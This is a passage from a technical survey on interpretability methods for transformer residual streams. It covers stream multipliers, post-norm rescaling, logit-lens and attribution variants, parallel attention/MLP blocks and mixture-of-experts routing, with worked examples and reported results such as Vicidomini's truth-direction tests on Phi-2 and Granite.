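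The total is exact, but its division into terms depends on a convention. Using the true sentence's s in the first two terms and the false sentence's P in the third would change the terms but not the total. Vicidomini therefore also ran an intervention, which runs through the real norm and so does not depend on how the total is divided. It held either the gate or the value at its average over the two sentences, in the three blocks after the one where truth was easiest to read. On Gemma-2-2B, holding the value raised AUC (the chance that a true statement scores above a false one) by 0.068, and holding the gate raised it by 0.032. The sampling error on each AUC was about 0.022.

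The raw size of a write is also hard to compare between models. In the block where truth was easiest to read, the MLP's write differed along the truth direction by 3.84 in Gemma-2-2B and by 0.092 in Llama-3.2-1B. Relative to the spread of the projections, the differences were 0.94 and 0.54 respectively. A fixed threshold on raw projections, which Vicidomini used at first, therefore corresponds to a different relative difference in each model.

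### Multipliers on writes and on the stream

Vicidomini gives Granite's update as h + λ(a + f), where a and f are the raw module outputs. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists λ as `residual_multiplier`, with a default of 1.0, but Granite 3.1 8B's configuration sets it to 0.22. Hooks that record a and f without the multiplier give a relative error of (1 − 0.22)/0.22, or about 3.5, at every token. This is probably the multiplier that made Vicidomini's check fail on one architecture.

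The embedding is not scaled by λ, so omitting λ makes every component look 4.5 times too large relative to the embedding. The ranking of components stays the same. The same configuration multiplies the embedding by 12 and divides the logits by 16. Omitting the multiplication makes the embedding's term too small, and omitting the division makes every term 16 times too large.

A fixed multiplier λ can be folded into each component's last matrix, giving a plain pre-norm model that computes the same function. An output norm can't be folded in this way because its scale depends on the input. Even its gain can't move into the last matrix, since the norm computes the RMS before applying the gain.

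Gemma 4 also scales the stream. Keras' *Gemma4Backbone model* describes four norms per block, before and after both attention and the MLP. In Google's *Source code for maxtext.models.gemma4*, part of a library for training models, each block ends by multiplying the whole stream by a learned number that starts at 1. Calling that number c_l:

```
h_l = c_l · ( h_(l-1) + a_l + f_l )

h_L = (c_1 ··· c_L) · h_0  +  Σ (c_l ··· c_L) · (a_l + f_l)
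```

Hooking the output norms correctly is therefore not enough. If each of 30 blocks multiplied the stream by 0.9, only 4% of the embedding would reach the end. In a reconstruction check on block l, with multiplier c_l, the discrepancy would be (c_l − 1) times the stream at the end of the block, before scaling. It would therefore point along the stream rather than along either component's write.

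The multipliers are the same for every input after training, so the stream can still be written as a clean sum. Dividing h_l by the product c_1 ··· c_l gives a stream in which nothing rescales earlier writes, and each block's write is divided by the multipliers of the blocks before it. If the multipliers are positive, the components read the same normalized input as before, because multiplying an RMSNorm's input by a positive number does not change its output. *GeoNorm* (2026) uses this property to show that dividing a pre-norm stream by a number that grows with depth does not affect the final normalized output.

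### Post-norm rescales earlier writes

In a post-norm model the multipliers depend on the input. Number the additions k = 1 ... K, with two per block. Let z_k be the vector added at step k and D_k the k-th norm's gain divided by its scale. Leaving out mean subtraction and biases:

```
h_k = D_k * ( h_(k-1) + z_k )

h_K = (D_1 * ··· * D_K) * h_0  +  Σ (D_k * ··· * D_K) * z_k
```

Each write is multiplied by every later normalization map D_k before it reaches the end of the stream. BERT-base has 12 blocks with two normalizations each, so its embedding passes through 24 of these maps. The scale inside D_k depends on everything written up to step k, so the final state is an exact sum of the rescaled writes only when all the scales are frozen. To check the reconstruction, one adds each write to the previous state, applies the norm and compares the result with the next state, rather than comparing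 the change in the stream with the recorded writes.

The two-dimensional example from earlier shows how much this can matter. The embedding is (1, 0) and attention adds (1, 2), giving (2, 2). An RMSNorm with a gain of 1 divides this by 2. Suppose the MLP still adds (3, −1), giving (4, 0), which the second norm divides by 2.83. Along the output direction (1, 1):

| Term | Projection of the raw write | Projection after later norms |
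|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 (17%) | 0.18 (12.5%) |
| Attention | 3 (50%) | 0.53 (37.5%) |
| MLP | 2 (33%) | 0.71 (50%) |

The MLP contributes more than attention, although adding up the raw writes would make attention the largest contributor. The embedding and the attention write pass through both norms, while the MLP's write passes through only the second.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) applied frozen norm scales to BERT to measure how much each input token contributed to the classifier's decision. For each block, the method divided the attention output and the previous state among source tokens, then applied each norm to every token's share using the scale of the full vector. Multiplying the resulting tables across blocks gave one score per input token. The paper compared these scores with gradient-based saliency, which multiplies each embedding by the output's gradient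 with respect to it.

| Norms included | SST2 (sentiment) | MNLI (inference) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| First only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The numbers are average rank correlations. Accounting for only one of the two norms was much worse than ignoring both, possibly because the second norm's gains partly undo the first's. The reference, saliency, is an approximation, so a correlation of 0.77 does not show that the scores are right. But noise in the reference would not easily explain a drop to −0.21. Modarressi and colleagues also left out the MLP's direct contribution, because its nonlinearity prevents an exact split among tokens. The MLP affects their scores only through the scale of the second norm.

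### A logit lens for the chess network Leela

In a post-norm model, the ordinary logit lens would skip every norm between the intermediate state and the final state. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) had to solve this problem in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* for Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The network has 15 post-norm blocks and uses DeepNorm, which multiplies the stream by a constant α (about 2.34 here) before each addition.

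In a pre-norm model, the lens applies the final norm and output matrix to the state at block l. This gives the same result as running the rest of the model with every later component's output set to zero. Sandmann and colleagues apply the same idea to Leela by zeroing the later outputs, but they let the state pass through all the later norms. They keep the norms' gains, drop their biases, and recompute the means and scales for the shortened computation. They also keep α, although it has no effect once the later outputs are zero, because the next norm divides it out. The network's move-selecting head then reads all 64 squares.

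The method recomputes the scales, so its result differs from a partial sum of the post-norm equation, which would use the scales from the full run. Like the ordinary lens, it assumes that the output head can decode the intermediate state. It also drops the biases, but keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

The readings correspond to playable chess. In a tournament between versions of the network that each played the lens's top-ranked move at one depth, the Elo rating rose from 351 at the input to 609 after the first block, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the full network. Sandmann and colleagues did not train a separate map for each layer, as the tuned lens does, because they wanted to study where intermediate readings disagree with the final output, and that training would penalize such disagreements.

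They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the full network played another. With so many layers, some of these could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the 63.4% that the lens still solved after the last attention layer. There, the method removes only the last MLP's output and a normalization layer's bias, so it is close to an ordinary ablation and needs few assumptions about earlier representations. Two other results use the lens only to select the puzzles. The network's separate evaluation head preferred the position after the winning move in 97.0% of cases, and steering the network away from a preference for safe play recovered the solution in 71.7%.

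### Folding and freezing the final norm

Pre-norm, sandwich-norm and output-only models usually apply one more norm between the stream and the output matrix. Folding that norm's gain into the matrix gives the first section's formula for a token's logit, u·h_L / ρ.

If the norm is a LayerNorm, one can subtract the mean from each write separately, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) states that LayerNorm and RMSNorm agree on vectors with zero mean, so the LayerNorm then acts as an RMSNorm. A learned bias adds a constant to each token's logit. Some interpretability libraries fold the norm's learned weights when they load a model, and their defaults have changed.

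Gemma 2's last step squeezes the logits into the range from −30 to 30. The terms of a direct logit attribution add up to the score before this cap, which turns a score of 30, for example, into a logit of 22.8. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has no such cap.

Freezing ρ makes the terms add up, but ρ depends on the writes. A write that points along the final stream makes the stream longer, and normalization then removes the extra length. Frozen-scale attribution gives such a write credit for the logit even though making it slightly larger or smaller would not change the logit.

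*READ* measures how far apart these two accounts are in VideoMamba, a state-space model that classifies videos. The direction to which the logit is sensitive is the gradient:

```
gradient = ( u − (u·ĥ) ĥ ) / ρ        ĥ = h_L / ‖h_L‖
```

This is u with the part along the stream removed. In VideoMamba, the removed part was 32–44% as long as u. Because it is perpendicular to the remainder, the remainder is 90–95% as long as u and points roughly 19–26 degrees away from it.

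Even a modest change of direction can reverse the sign of a small term, and a single gradient at the end has another problem. It describes tiny changes, whereas the median block in VideoMamba moved the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first block moved it by 97%. The remedy in *READ* is to average the gradient along the straight line from the stream before a block to the stream after it. Let g(h) be the logit one gets by applying the final norm and output row to h, and let G_l be the averaged gradient for block l. Then:

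```
G_l · (h_l − h_(l-1)) = g(h_l) − g(h_(l-1))
```

Summed over all blocks, these terms equal the final logit minus the logit read from the embedding. In VideoMamba, the median relative error of this sum was 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, while terms computed with the gradient at the end recovered only 24–35% of the plain sum. The averaged direction was closer to the end gradient in the last block (cosine similarity 0.9997) than in the first (0.938).

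The quantity g(h_l) is also the logit lens reading at block l, so a block's total under the averaged gradient is the change in that reading when the block writes. The averaged gradient also lets us divide this change among the parts of the block's write, such as the contributions of different video patches.

Adding a final RMSNorm to the pre-norm version of the two-dimensional example gives a final stream of (5, 1), a ρ of 3.61 and a logit of 1.66. The three methods then assign these contributions, with attention and the MLP as separate steps for the averaged gradient:

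| Term | Frozen scale | Gradient at the end | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.28 | −0.04 | 1.41 (starting value) |
| Attention write | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| MLP write | 0.55 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Total | 1.66 | 0 | 1.66 |

The MLP supplies a third of the logit when the scale is frozen, but removing its write would raise the logit from 1.66 to 2.00, because the write increases the stream's length by a larger proportion than it increases the stream's component in the output direction. Frozen-scale attribution divides the final logit among the components, given the final length of the stream. The gradient at the end predicts the effect of a tiny change to a write. Its terms always sum to zero if they include the embedding, because scaling the embedding and every other write by the same factor leaves the logit unchanged. The averaged gradient measures how the prediction changed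 as each write was added, so its results depend on the order of the blocks.

All three leave out effects that pass through later components. *READ* treats the later blocks as passing the stream along unchanged, so its scores for individual tokens are approximate, although the totals are exact.

*READ* compared the three directions by using each one to rank parts of 2,000 video clips per dataset, then adding or removing the highest-ranked parts first. A better ranking makes the prediction rise faster when parts are added and fall faster when they are removed, which widens the gap between the two curves. For patches within frames on Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions, the gap was 0.396 with the output row, 0.420 with the gradient at the end and 0.433 with the averaged gradient. On Something-Something v2, which shows people handling objects, the gaps were 0.348, 0.360 and 0.364. For ranking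 whole frames on that dataset, the output row did as well as the averaged gradient.

The advantage is consistent for patches but fairly small. The comparison also somewhat favors the averaged gradient, because the method's other settings were tuned using that direction. VideoMamba is not a transformer, and the effect could differ in size in a language model.

In the formula, the part of u that the gradient removes has length |logit|/√d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. For the margin between two tokens, u is the difference between their rows, and the margin replaces the logit. If the two tokens have almost equal logits, the removed part is close to zero, and frozen-scale attribution gives nearly the same terms as the gradient at the end.

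## Attention and MLP computed in parallel

In the designs covered so far, the MLP in each block reads the stream after attention has written to it. In a parallel block, attention and the MLP both read the stream as it enters the block, and the model adds both outputs to it. The final stream is still an exact sum of writes, but a block's attention no longer affects the MLP in the same block.

### The parallel update

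With N for a norm, the sequential block and the two common versions of the parallel block are:

```
sequential        a_l = Attn_l( N_1(h_(l-1)) )
                  h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + MLP_l( N_2(h_(l-1) + a_l) )

shared norm       h_l = h_(l-1) + Attn_l( N(h_(l-1)) )   + MLP_l( N(h_(l-1)) )

separate norms    h_l = h_(l-1) + Attn_l( N_1(h_(l-1)) ) + MLP_l( N_2(h_(l-1)) )
```

GPT-J, PaLM, Phi-2, Falcon-7B and Cohere's Command models share one norm between attention and the MLP, while GPT-NeoX, Pythia and Falcon-40B have two. Two norms applied to the same vector divide it by the same number, so they differ only in their learned gains and biases. Folding these gains and biases into the neighbouring weights makes the one-norm and two-norm parallel equations identical.

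When attention and the MLP share a norm, patching its output changes the input to both, so a researcher who wants to change only the MLP's input has to hook the MLP itself. Code that folds the shared norm's gain into attention's weights must also fold it into the MLP's.

Developers use parallel blocks for speed. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports that the parallel block matched the performance of the usual one and gave significantly higher throughput. Cohere trained the model on many GPUs, which have to exchange data during the attention step. Because the MLP doesn't wait for attention, each GPU can run the MLP's matrix multiplications during those exchanges.

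### Which models use it

*transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, a documentation page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, lists GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some Falcon models as having parallel blocks. Google's PaLM also had them. Newer generations do not always keep the design. Phi-3 and Falcon 3 have sequential blocks, as do the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models discussed earlier.

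Command A is the clearest recent example of a parallel model. Cohere released Command A's successor, Command A+, on May 20, 2026 (Cohere, *Command A+*, 2026). Its model card, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, describes a mixture-of-experts model with the same pattern of attention layers as Command A, but does not mention parallel blocks.

A model family's name is therefore weak evidence of the layout. The code may not be enough either. In the model-training library EasyDeL, for example, the GPT-NeoX block supports both layouts, and the model's configuration selects one. A direct test is to zero the attention output in one block and check whether that block's MLP output changes. It stays exactly the same if the block is parallel and almost always changes if the block is sequential.

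### The sum survives but the middle state does not

In a parallel model, as in a sequential one, the residual stream before the final norm is the sum of the component outputs, so direct logit attribution and splitting the attention output among heads work as before. Direct logit attribution is slightly more complete in the last block of a parallel model. In a sequential model, the last attention layer also affects the output through the last MLP, but in a parallel model it does so only directly and through the final norm's scale.

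*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) covers both layouts with one equation, in which the MLP's contribution is a function of the stream entering the block and an extra argument. That argument can be the state after attention in a sequential block, and is unnecessary in a parallel block. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) presents the sequential update, including the state after attention, as the general equation for language models. It then concludes that features in the stream are linear combinations of earlier components' outputs. That conclusion also holds for parallel models, although their blocks have no separate state between attention and the MLP.

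One can still calculate h_(l-1) + a_l in a parallel model, but no component takes it as input. It is a partial sum, just as h_(l-1) + f_l is. TransformerLens omits its mid-block hook for these models. GPT-NeoX code often calls the MLP's norm `post_attention_layernorm`, although in a parallel block the norm's input is h_(l-1). A logit lens applied to that input would give the same result as at the end of the previous block, so attention would appear to contribute nothing.

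A lens reading of h_(l-1) + a_l has a different problem, because the analyst must choose which write to add first. In the earlier two-dimensional example with a final RMSNorm, adding attention first changed the lens reading by +0.59 for attention and −0.34 for the MLP. If the same MLP write were added first, the contributions would be +0.64 for attention and −0.39 for the MLP. A parallel model's computation doesn't supply an order as a sequential model's does, so it is safer to read the lens only between blocks.

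Interventions on a parallel model are still valid, but they can measure something different than in a sequential model. Nishikawa and colleagues suppressed attention's writes in Pythia-410M, a parallel model with 24 blocks, from a chosen block onward, and found that starting later generally changed the predictions less. In a sequential model, the same intervention would also change the input to the MLP in the first suppressed block. For example, suppressing attention only in the last block would remove just its direct effect on Pythia's predictions, but in a sequential model it would also remove attention's effect through the last MLP. The layout could therefore explain part of any difference between the two models' results.

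### A connection that does not exist

A small change turns the two-dimensional example into a parallel block. The embedding, attention write and output direction are still (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 1), and there is no normalization. The MLP's neuron now outputs the first coordinate of its input, or zero if that is negative, and the MLP writes this output times (3, −1). The MLP reads only the embedding, (1, 0), so it writes (3, −1). The final stream is (5, 1) and the logit is 6, with 1 from the embedding, 3 from attention and 2 from the MLP.

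An analyst who assumes sequential order would take the MLP's input to be (2, 2). Several standard calculations then give attention another 2 logits through the MLP:

- Running the MLP on (2, 2) and on (1, 0) gives writes of (6, −2) and (3, −1). These contribute 4 and 2 logits, a difference of 2.
- The gradient of the logit with respect to the MLP's input is (2, 0). Its dot product with attention's write is 2.
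- Subtracting attention's write from the MLP's real input changes that input from (1, 0) to (0, −2). The neuron shuts off, and the logit falls by 2.

The subtraction removes a vector that was never in the MLP's input, so it doesn't confirm the other two results, though it can look like causal confirmation because it is a real intervention on the network. Zeroing the attention output where attention produces it gives the right answer. The MLP still writes (3, −1), and the logit falls from 6 to 3. Attention's total effect is therefore just its direct contribution of 3, and counting the false connection would raise it to 5.

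Recomputing the MLP's output from its assumed input exposes this mistake, which the reconstruction check can't detect because it doesn't test what a component reads. The recomputed output, (6, −2), differs from the recorded write by 100% of that write's length. Researchers can do the same for any component whose input they inferred from the stream instead of recording.

Methods that divide a fixed amount of credit are less likely to reveal the problem. Half of the assumed first coordinate of 2 comes from the embedding and half from attention, so such a method would split the MLP's 2 logits equally between them. The total would still be 6, even though both logits should be credited to the embedding.

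### Rewiring circuit graphs and substitute MLPs

Circuit-discovery methods represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are possible connections, then search for the edges that matter to a task. The MLP in block l needs a different list of incoming edges in each layout:

```
sequential    MLP_l reads  h_0 + Σ (a_k + f_k) + a_l      k = 1 ... l−1
parallel      MLP_l reads  h_0 + Σ (a_k + f_k)            k = 1 ... l−1
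```

Attention has the same incoming edges in sequential and parallel blocks. Pythia-410M has 24 blocks with 16 heads each, so a graph that assumes sequential blocks has 4,800 head-to-MLP edges at a single token position. Of these, 384 (8%) run from a head to the MLP in its own block, and they don't exist in the model because it computes the two in parallel. Deleting these edges also removes every longer path that used them.

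These edges can matter in a sequential model, so a graph that wrongly includes them could give them high scores. Earlier path-patching work on GPT-2, a sequential model, found that the MLP in block 9 relies on a head in the same block when the model compares years. Chen and colleagues ranked that MLP's inputs by credit, leaving out the embedding and first-layer components, and the head had a median rank of 3.5 out of 55.

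Chen and colleagues also applied their method to Pythia. They described a pre-norm block the same way for both model families and did not discuss the parallel layout. To test their interaction scores, they subtracted a component's vector from the inputs of later norms and measured the damage. If "later" included the MLP in a head's own block, the score and the test would both include the false edge, so agreement between them could not rule out the error. The false edge would probably make little difference to the total for a head in an early block, which has many real edges, but for a head in the last block it would be the only edge to an MLP.

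Trained substitutes for MLPs, such as those in attribution graphs, need the same correction. The substitute for block l must be trained on the MLP's actual input, which in a parallel model is the normalized h_(l-1). Training it on h_(l-1) + a_l might still give a low error, because a single attention write is often small compared with the stream. But its features could respond to information in a_l that the real MLP never received.

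The edges between features also change. If a head in block 6 copies a feature from an earlier token, the copy can influence features in block 6's MLP in a sequential model, but only those in later MLPs in a parallel model. An attribution graph of the parallel model should therefore connect the copy only to MLP features in block 7 or later.

### The Phi-2 test

Vicidomini tested whether a pattern found in sequential models depends on the order of attention and the MLP. In those models, attention's writes tended to support a direction separating true sentences from false ones, while the MLP's writes opposed it. Before the run, Vicidomini predicted that Phi-2, a parallel model, would not show this pattern.

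The result depends on which state supplies the truth direction. The pre frame fits it to the stream plus the block's attention write, leaving out the MLP write. The post frame fits it to the block's full output. The score for a write is the difference between its average projections for true and false sentences, divided by the spread of the projections. Positive scores support the truth direction and negative scores oppose it. The table compares Phi-2 with four sequential models near the block where truth was easiest to read:

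| Model | Block | Attention, pre frame | MLP, pre frame | MLP, post frame | Next block's MLP, post frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 | +1.31 | −0.41 | +0.57 | −0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | +1.38 | −1.16 | +0.69 | −1.23 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | +1.26 | −1.17 | +0.54 | −0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | +1.63 | −1.43 | +0.49 | −1.25 |
| Phi-2 | 16 | +1.18 | −0.71 | −0.06 | −0.84 |

In the pre frame, Phi-2 had the same pattern as the sequential models, so the prediction failed. The scores two blocks earlier and two blocks later agreed, at +1.14 and +0.59 for attention and −0.64 and −0.70 for the MLP. In the post frame, the sequential models' MLPs supported the truth direction in the block used to fit it, then opposed it in the next block. Phi-2's MLP had no supportive phase, with scores of −0.08, −0.06 and 0.00 in the three fitted blocks.

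A separate table of scores at each model's peak lists −0.84 for Phi-2's MLP there and −0.71 one block later. The −0.84 matches the next-block score above, so that row may be off by one block, but the MLP has no supportive phase in either version.

The pre frame is awkward for Phi-2 because it uses the state between attention and the MLP, which parallel blocks don't have. It also favours attention, because attention's write helps determine the direction. The next-block scores avoid both problems for the MLP, since block 17's MLP reads a normalized copy of block 16's output. These scores were −0.42, −0.84 and −0.63 for directions fitted at blocks 14, 16 and 18, so Phi-2's MLPs opposed the truth direction in a state that the model does compute.

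An ablation supports the same conclusion. Vicidomini zeroed either the MLP writes or the attention writes across the three blocks after the peak and measured how well the truth could be read at the end. Zeroing the MLPs raised AUC from 0.655 to 0.711, and zeroing attention lowered it to 0.630. Given the sampling error, the evidence is stronger for the MLPs than for attention.

Phi-2 alone is enough to show that attention and the MLP can oppose each other without sequential blocks, but it is much weaker evidence that parallel blocks cause the missing supportive phase. The post frame favours the MLP because it includes the MLP's own write. It raised the MLP's score over the pre frame by 0.65 in Phi-2 and by 0.98 to 1.92 in the four sequential models. Phi-2 may therefore have a weaker version of the same effect. A sequential model can also have a weak supportive phase, as OLMo-2-1B scored only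 +0.14 at its peak.

Phi-2 was the only one of the 14 models with parallel blocks and also the only one with an ungated MLP, so either difference could be responsible, as could its training data. Command R7B would be a useful comparison because Cohere describes it as architecturally similar to Command A, which combines parallel blocks with gated MLPs. Training two GPT-NeoX models that differ only in layout would isolate the layout's effect more directly.

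## Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces a block's MLP with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. The layer still adds a single vector to the residual stream, and within one run that vector is exactly the sum of the contributions from the experts that ran. However, a small change in the stream can change which experts run, and this causes problems when we compare runs.

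### The router and the layer's write

The router is a matrix with one row r_e per expert. It gives each expert a score for the current token's normalized stream x. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the weighted outputs:

```
z_e(x) = r_e · x                        score of expert e
T(x)   = the k experts with the highest scores
g_e(x) = exp(z_e) / Σ exp(z_j)          j over T(x), or over all experts
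f(x)   = Σ g_e(x) E_e(x)                e over T(x)
```

If the sum in the third line covers only the selected experts, their weights add up to 1. This renormalization makes an expert's weight depend on which other experts are selected. Mixtral-8x7B runs 2 of 8 experts per layer, Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs 8 of 256. Some models, such as GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also have shared experts, which process every token and add their own terms to f(x).

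The total f(x) enters the stream as one term, as the output of a dense MLP (one without routing) does, so the two Granite models Vicidomini tested passed the reconstruction check despite their MoE layers. Direct logit attribution can also split this term by expert, because u·f(x) is the sum over experts e of g_e(x) times u·E_e(x).

Each expert contributes g_e E_e to the residual stream, which is its output E_e multiplied by its weight g_e. A hook on the expert's output records E_e without the weight, so the contribution of an expert with a weight of 0.1 looks ten times too large. Comparing the sum of the recorded expert contributions with the layer's total output shows this error, as well as a missing shared expert.

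Gemma 4 needs one more step, because it normalizes the mixture of routed experts before adding it to the stream. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, write this out. With B_e for an expert's scaled output and θ for the norm's gain, the routed write is:

```
θ * Σ g_e B_e / rms( Σ g_j B_j )
```

The experts' terms add up exactly if each is divided by the rms from the full run, but removing one expert changes the rms and so rescales the others. The same is true of attention heads in front of an output norm.

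### A patch that replaces one expert

The two-dimensional example from earlier sections can show what happens when the routing changes. The stream entering the MoE layer is (2, 2), made up of the embedding (1, 0) and an attention write of (1, 2). The output direction is (1, 1), and there are no norms. The layer has three experts and runs two, with renormalized weights:

| Expert | Router score for stream (x₁, x₂) | Output | Projection onto (1, 1) |
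|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | (1, 1) | 2 |
| B | 0.5 x₂ | (4, 0) | 4 |
| C | 0.45 x₁ | (0, −4) | −4 |

Each expert's output is constant here, so only the routing can change what the layer writes. At (2, 2) the scores are 2, 1 and 0.9, so experts A and B run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The logit is 4 + 1.46 + 1.08 = 6.54.

Suppose a researcher patches the attention write from (1, 2) to (1, 1.6). The stream becomes (2, 1.6), and B's score falls to 0.8, just below C's. The measured effect depends on how much of the routing the researcher freezes:

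| Treatment of routing | Experts and weights | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | A 0.73, B 0.27 | 6.54 | |
| Selection and weights frozen | A 0.73, B 0.27 | 6.14 | −0.40 |
| Selection frozen, weights recomputed | A 0.77, B 0.23 | 6.06 | −0.48 |
| Everything recomputed | A 0.75, C 0.25 | 4.10 | −2.44 |

The real model's response is about six times the estimate with frozen coefficients. A gradient at the original point does no better, predicting −0.48. The model switches from B to C when the second coordinate passes 1.8, and the logit immediately drops by 2.00. The derivatives on either side of that point do not capture this drop.

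Frozen routing measures the patch's effect through the experts that originally ran. This measurement can be useful, but reporting it as the model's response to the patch is an error that is easy to miss.

The phrase "removing an expert" is just as ambiguous. In the original run, deleting B's write lowers the logit by 1.08, which matches direct logit attribution. If A's weight then rises to 1, the logit drops by 0.54. If the router can't select B and selects C instead, the logit drops by 2.04.

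### Frozen and recomputed routing in real models

Xu and colleagues tested such switches in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced active experts with inactive ones in up to three layers and measured the change in the logit difference between the reference answer and a competing token. They tried to predict this change from first and second derivatives at five points along the path from the original expert outputs to the replacements. The model recomputed its routing at every point.

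On 24 questions, with edits to two or three layers at a time, the predictions were off by an average of 0.0553 logits for Qwen and 0.1215 for Gemma. When Xu and colleagues reran the edits with the other layers held to their original expert sets, but let the routing weights change, the errors fell to 0.00025 and 0.0014. Under natural routing, using twenty points instead of five barely reduced the error. Xu and colleagues also prove that, as the points get closer together, this kind of estimate converges to the smooth part of the change and leaves out the jumps.

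Switches were common. At least one unedited layer changed its experts in 91.5% of the edits to Qwen and 83.5% of those to Gemma.

Freezing the routing to the original expert sets preserved 91–93% of the average effect size, but the effects of individual edits changed much more than the average did. On Qwen, the typical gap between an edit's natural and frozen effects was 0.058 logits, more than half the average natural effect of 0.108. On Gemma, the gap was 0.123, compared with an average natural effect of 0.401. Ranking experts by frozen effects could therefore produce a considerably different order from ranking them by natural effects.

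Xu and colleagues also built a correction that estimates later switches from recorded router scores and the outputs of candidate experts, including those that did not run. It reduced the prediction error by 60–63% on three sets of questions for Qwen and by 22–47% for Gemma. The correction currently takes more compute than running the edited model, so direct intervention is still the better option for anyone who can run the forward passes.

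The same discontinuities affect integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path between two inputs to assign credits that add up to the change in output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found that the credits did not add up on an MoE model, and that freezing expert selection removed most of the gap. On some other MoE models, the gap stayed large even with expert selection frozen.

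Changing only the routing can also affect a model's behaviour. *RouteVerify* (2026) swapped the routing in every MoE layer and found effects in all nine model checkpoints it tested. These effects were larger than those of random changes of matched size, though only barely in OLMoE.

### Reproducing a recorded run

Routing can change even when the prompt and the model stay the same. Developers have studied this mostly in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another recomputes the model's probabilities for training. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, gives an example in which the first program sends a token to experts 2 and 7 and the second sends it to 2 and 8. The weights are the same, but the programs use different numerical precision. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem for tokens close to a router's decision boundary.

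*Variational Routing* (2026) reports that expert selection became much less stable when the router's input contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the average embedding length. The 0.5% figure may make the router seem more fragile than it is, because if the noise was independent in each coordinate, the whole noise vector in a 1,000-dimensional stream would be about 16% as long as the average embedding.

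The usual remedy is to record which experts ran in the first program and reuse that selection in the second. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) fixes only the selection, and the second program recomputes the mixing weights from its own router scores. *Relax* (2026) reports that this reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

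Interpretability researchers can store the same record in about 1.5 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, 48 layers and 8 experts per layer. They can then check whether two runs used the same experts before subtracting one run's activations from the other's.

The experts a token uses can also depend on the other prompts in its batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) describes a faster inference method in which each token keeps its highest-scoring experts and then uses others that the batch has already activated. The same prompt can therefore pass through different experts when the model processes it alone.

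Some software gives each expert a fixed number of slots per batch, and tokens that exceed the limit are dropped, meaning they skip that expert. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) trained sparse dictionaries on expert outputs and guarded against this by stopping the run with an error if any token was dropped. Recomputing the outputs of all the selected experts and comparing their weighted sum with the layer's output would also detect a dropped token. A reconstruction check would miss it, because the reduced output is what enters the stream.

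### The Granite result

Many interpretability studies subtract the activations for one prompt from those for a closely matched prompt. In an MoE layer, the two prompts can use different experts, and the difference between their writes then has three parts:

```
f(x) − f(x') =   Σ [ g_e(x) E_e(x) − g_e(x') E_e(x') ]    experts used by both
               + Σ g_e(x) E_e(x)                          experts used only for x
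               − Σ g_e(x') E_e(x')                        experts used only for x'
```

Only the first part compares the same function on two inputs. In the worked example, the patch didn't change any expert's output, but it changed what the layer added to the residual stream by 2.04 along the output direction.

Vicidomini suggested that this could explain an unexpected result. Vicidomini had predicted that the two Granite models would match the dense models, in which attention supported the truth direction and the MLP opposed it. The scores below use the pre frame, as in the Phi-2 test, at three blocks in each model:

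| Model | Component | Block 17 | Block 19 | Block 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3B | Attention | +0.17 | +1.12 | +0.22 |
| Granite 3B | MoE layer | −0.12 | +0.47 | −0.05 |
| Granite 1B | Attention | +0.03 | +1.14 | +0.61 |
| Granite 1B | MoE layer | +0.04 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

Attention behaved much as it did in the dense models, but Vicidomini judged that the MoE layers did not, comparing their block-19 scores of +0.47 and −0.58 with a dense range of −0.41 to −1.43. Vicidomini proposed that the router may send the true and false sentences to different experts. The difference between the layer's outputs for the two sentences would then mix two functions, which would weaken any score based on it. Vicidomini did not test this but suggested counting how many experts the two sentences share.

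The deviation is less clear than this account suggests. The smaller model's −0.58 falls inside the dense range, and its truth signal peaked at block 11, well before the blocks in the table. The remaining evidence for it is the larger model's +0.47, which appears at only one of three blocks. Different experts could easily weaken a score, but there is no particular reason they would reverse its sign.

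An ablation also makes the Granite models look more like the others. When Vicidomini zeroed the MoE writes in the three blocks after the peak, AUC rose from 0.570 to 0.701 in the larger model and from 0.607 to 0.682 in the smaller one. Removing the MLP writes also raised AUC in the dense models.

Besides counting shared experts, one could run the false sentence with the experts selected for the true sentence and measure the score again. If the larger model's +0.47 became negative, that would be good evidence for the explanation. When the two sentences use different experts, an MLP write also can't be split into gate and value terms, because the layer has no single gate to compare across them. Vicidomini therefore left that analysis out for Granite.

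### Crediting individual experts

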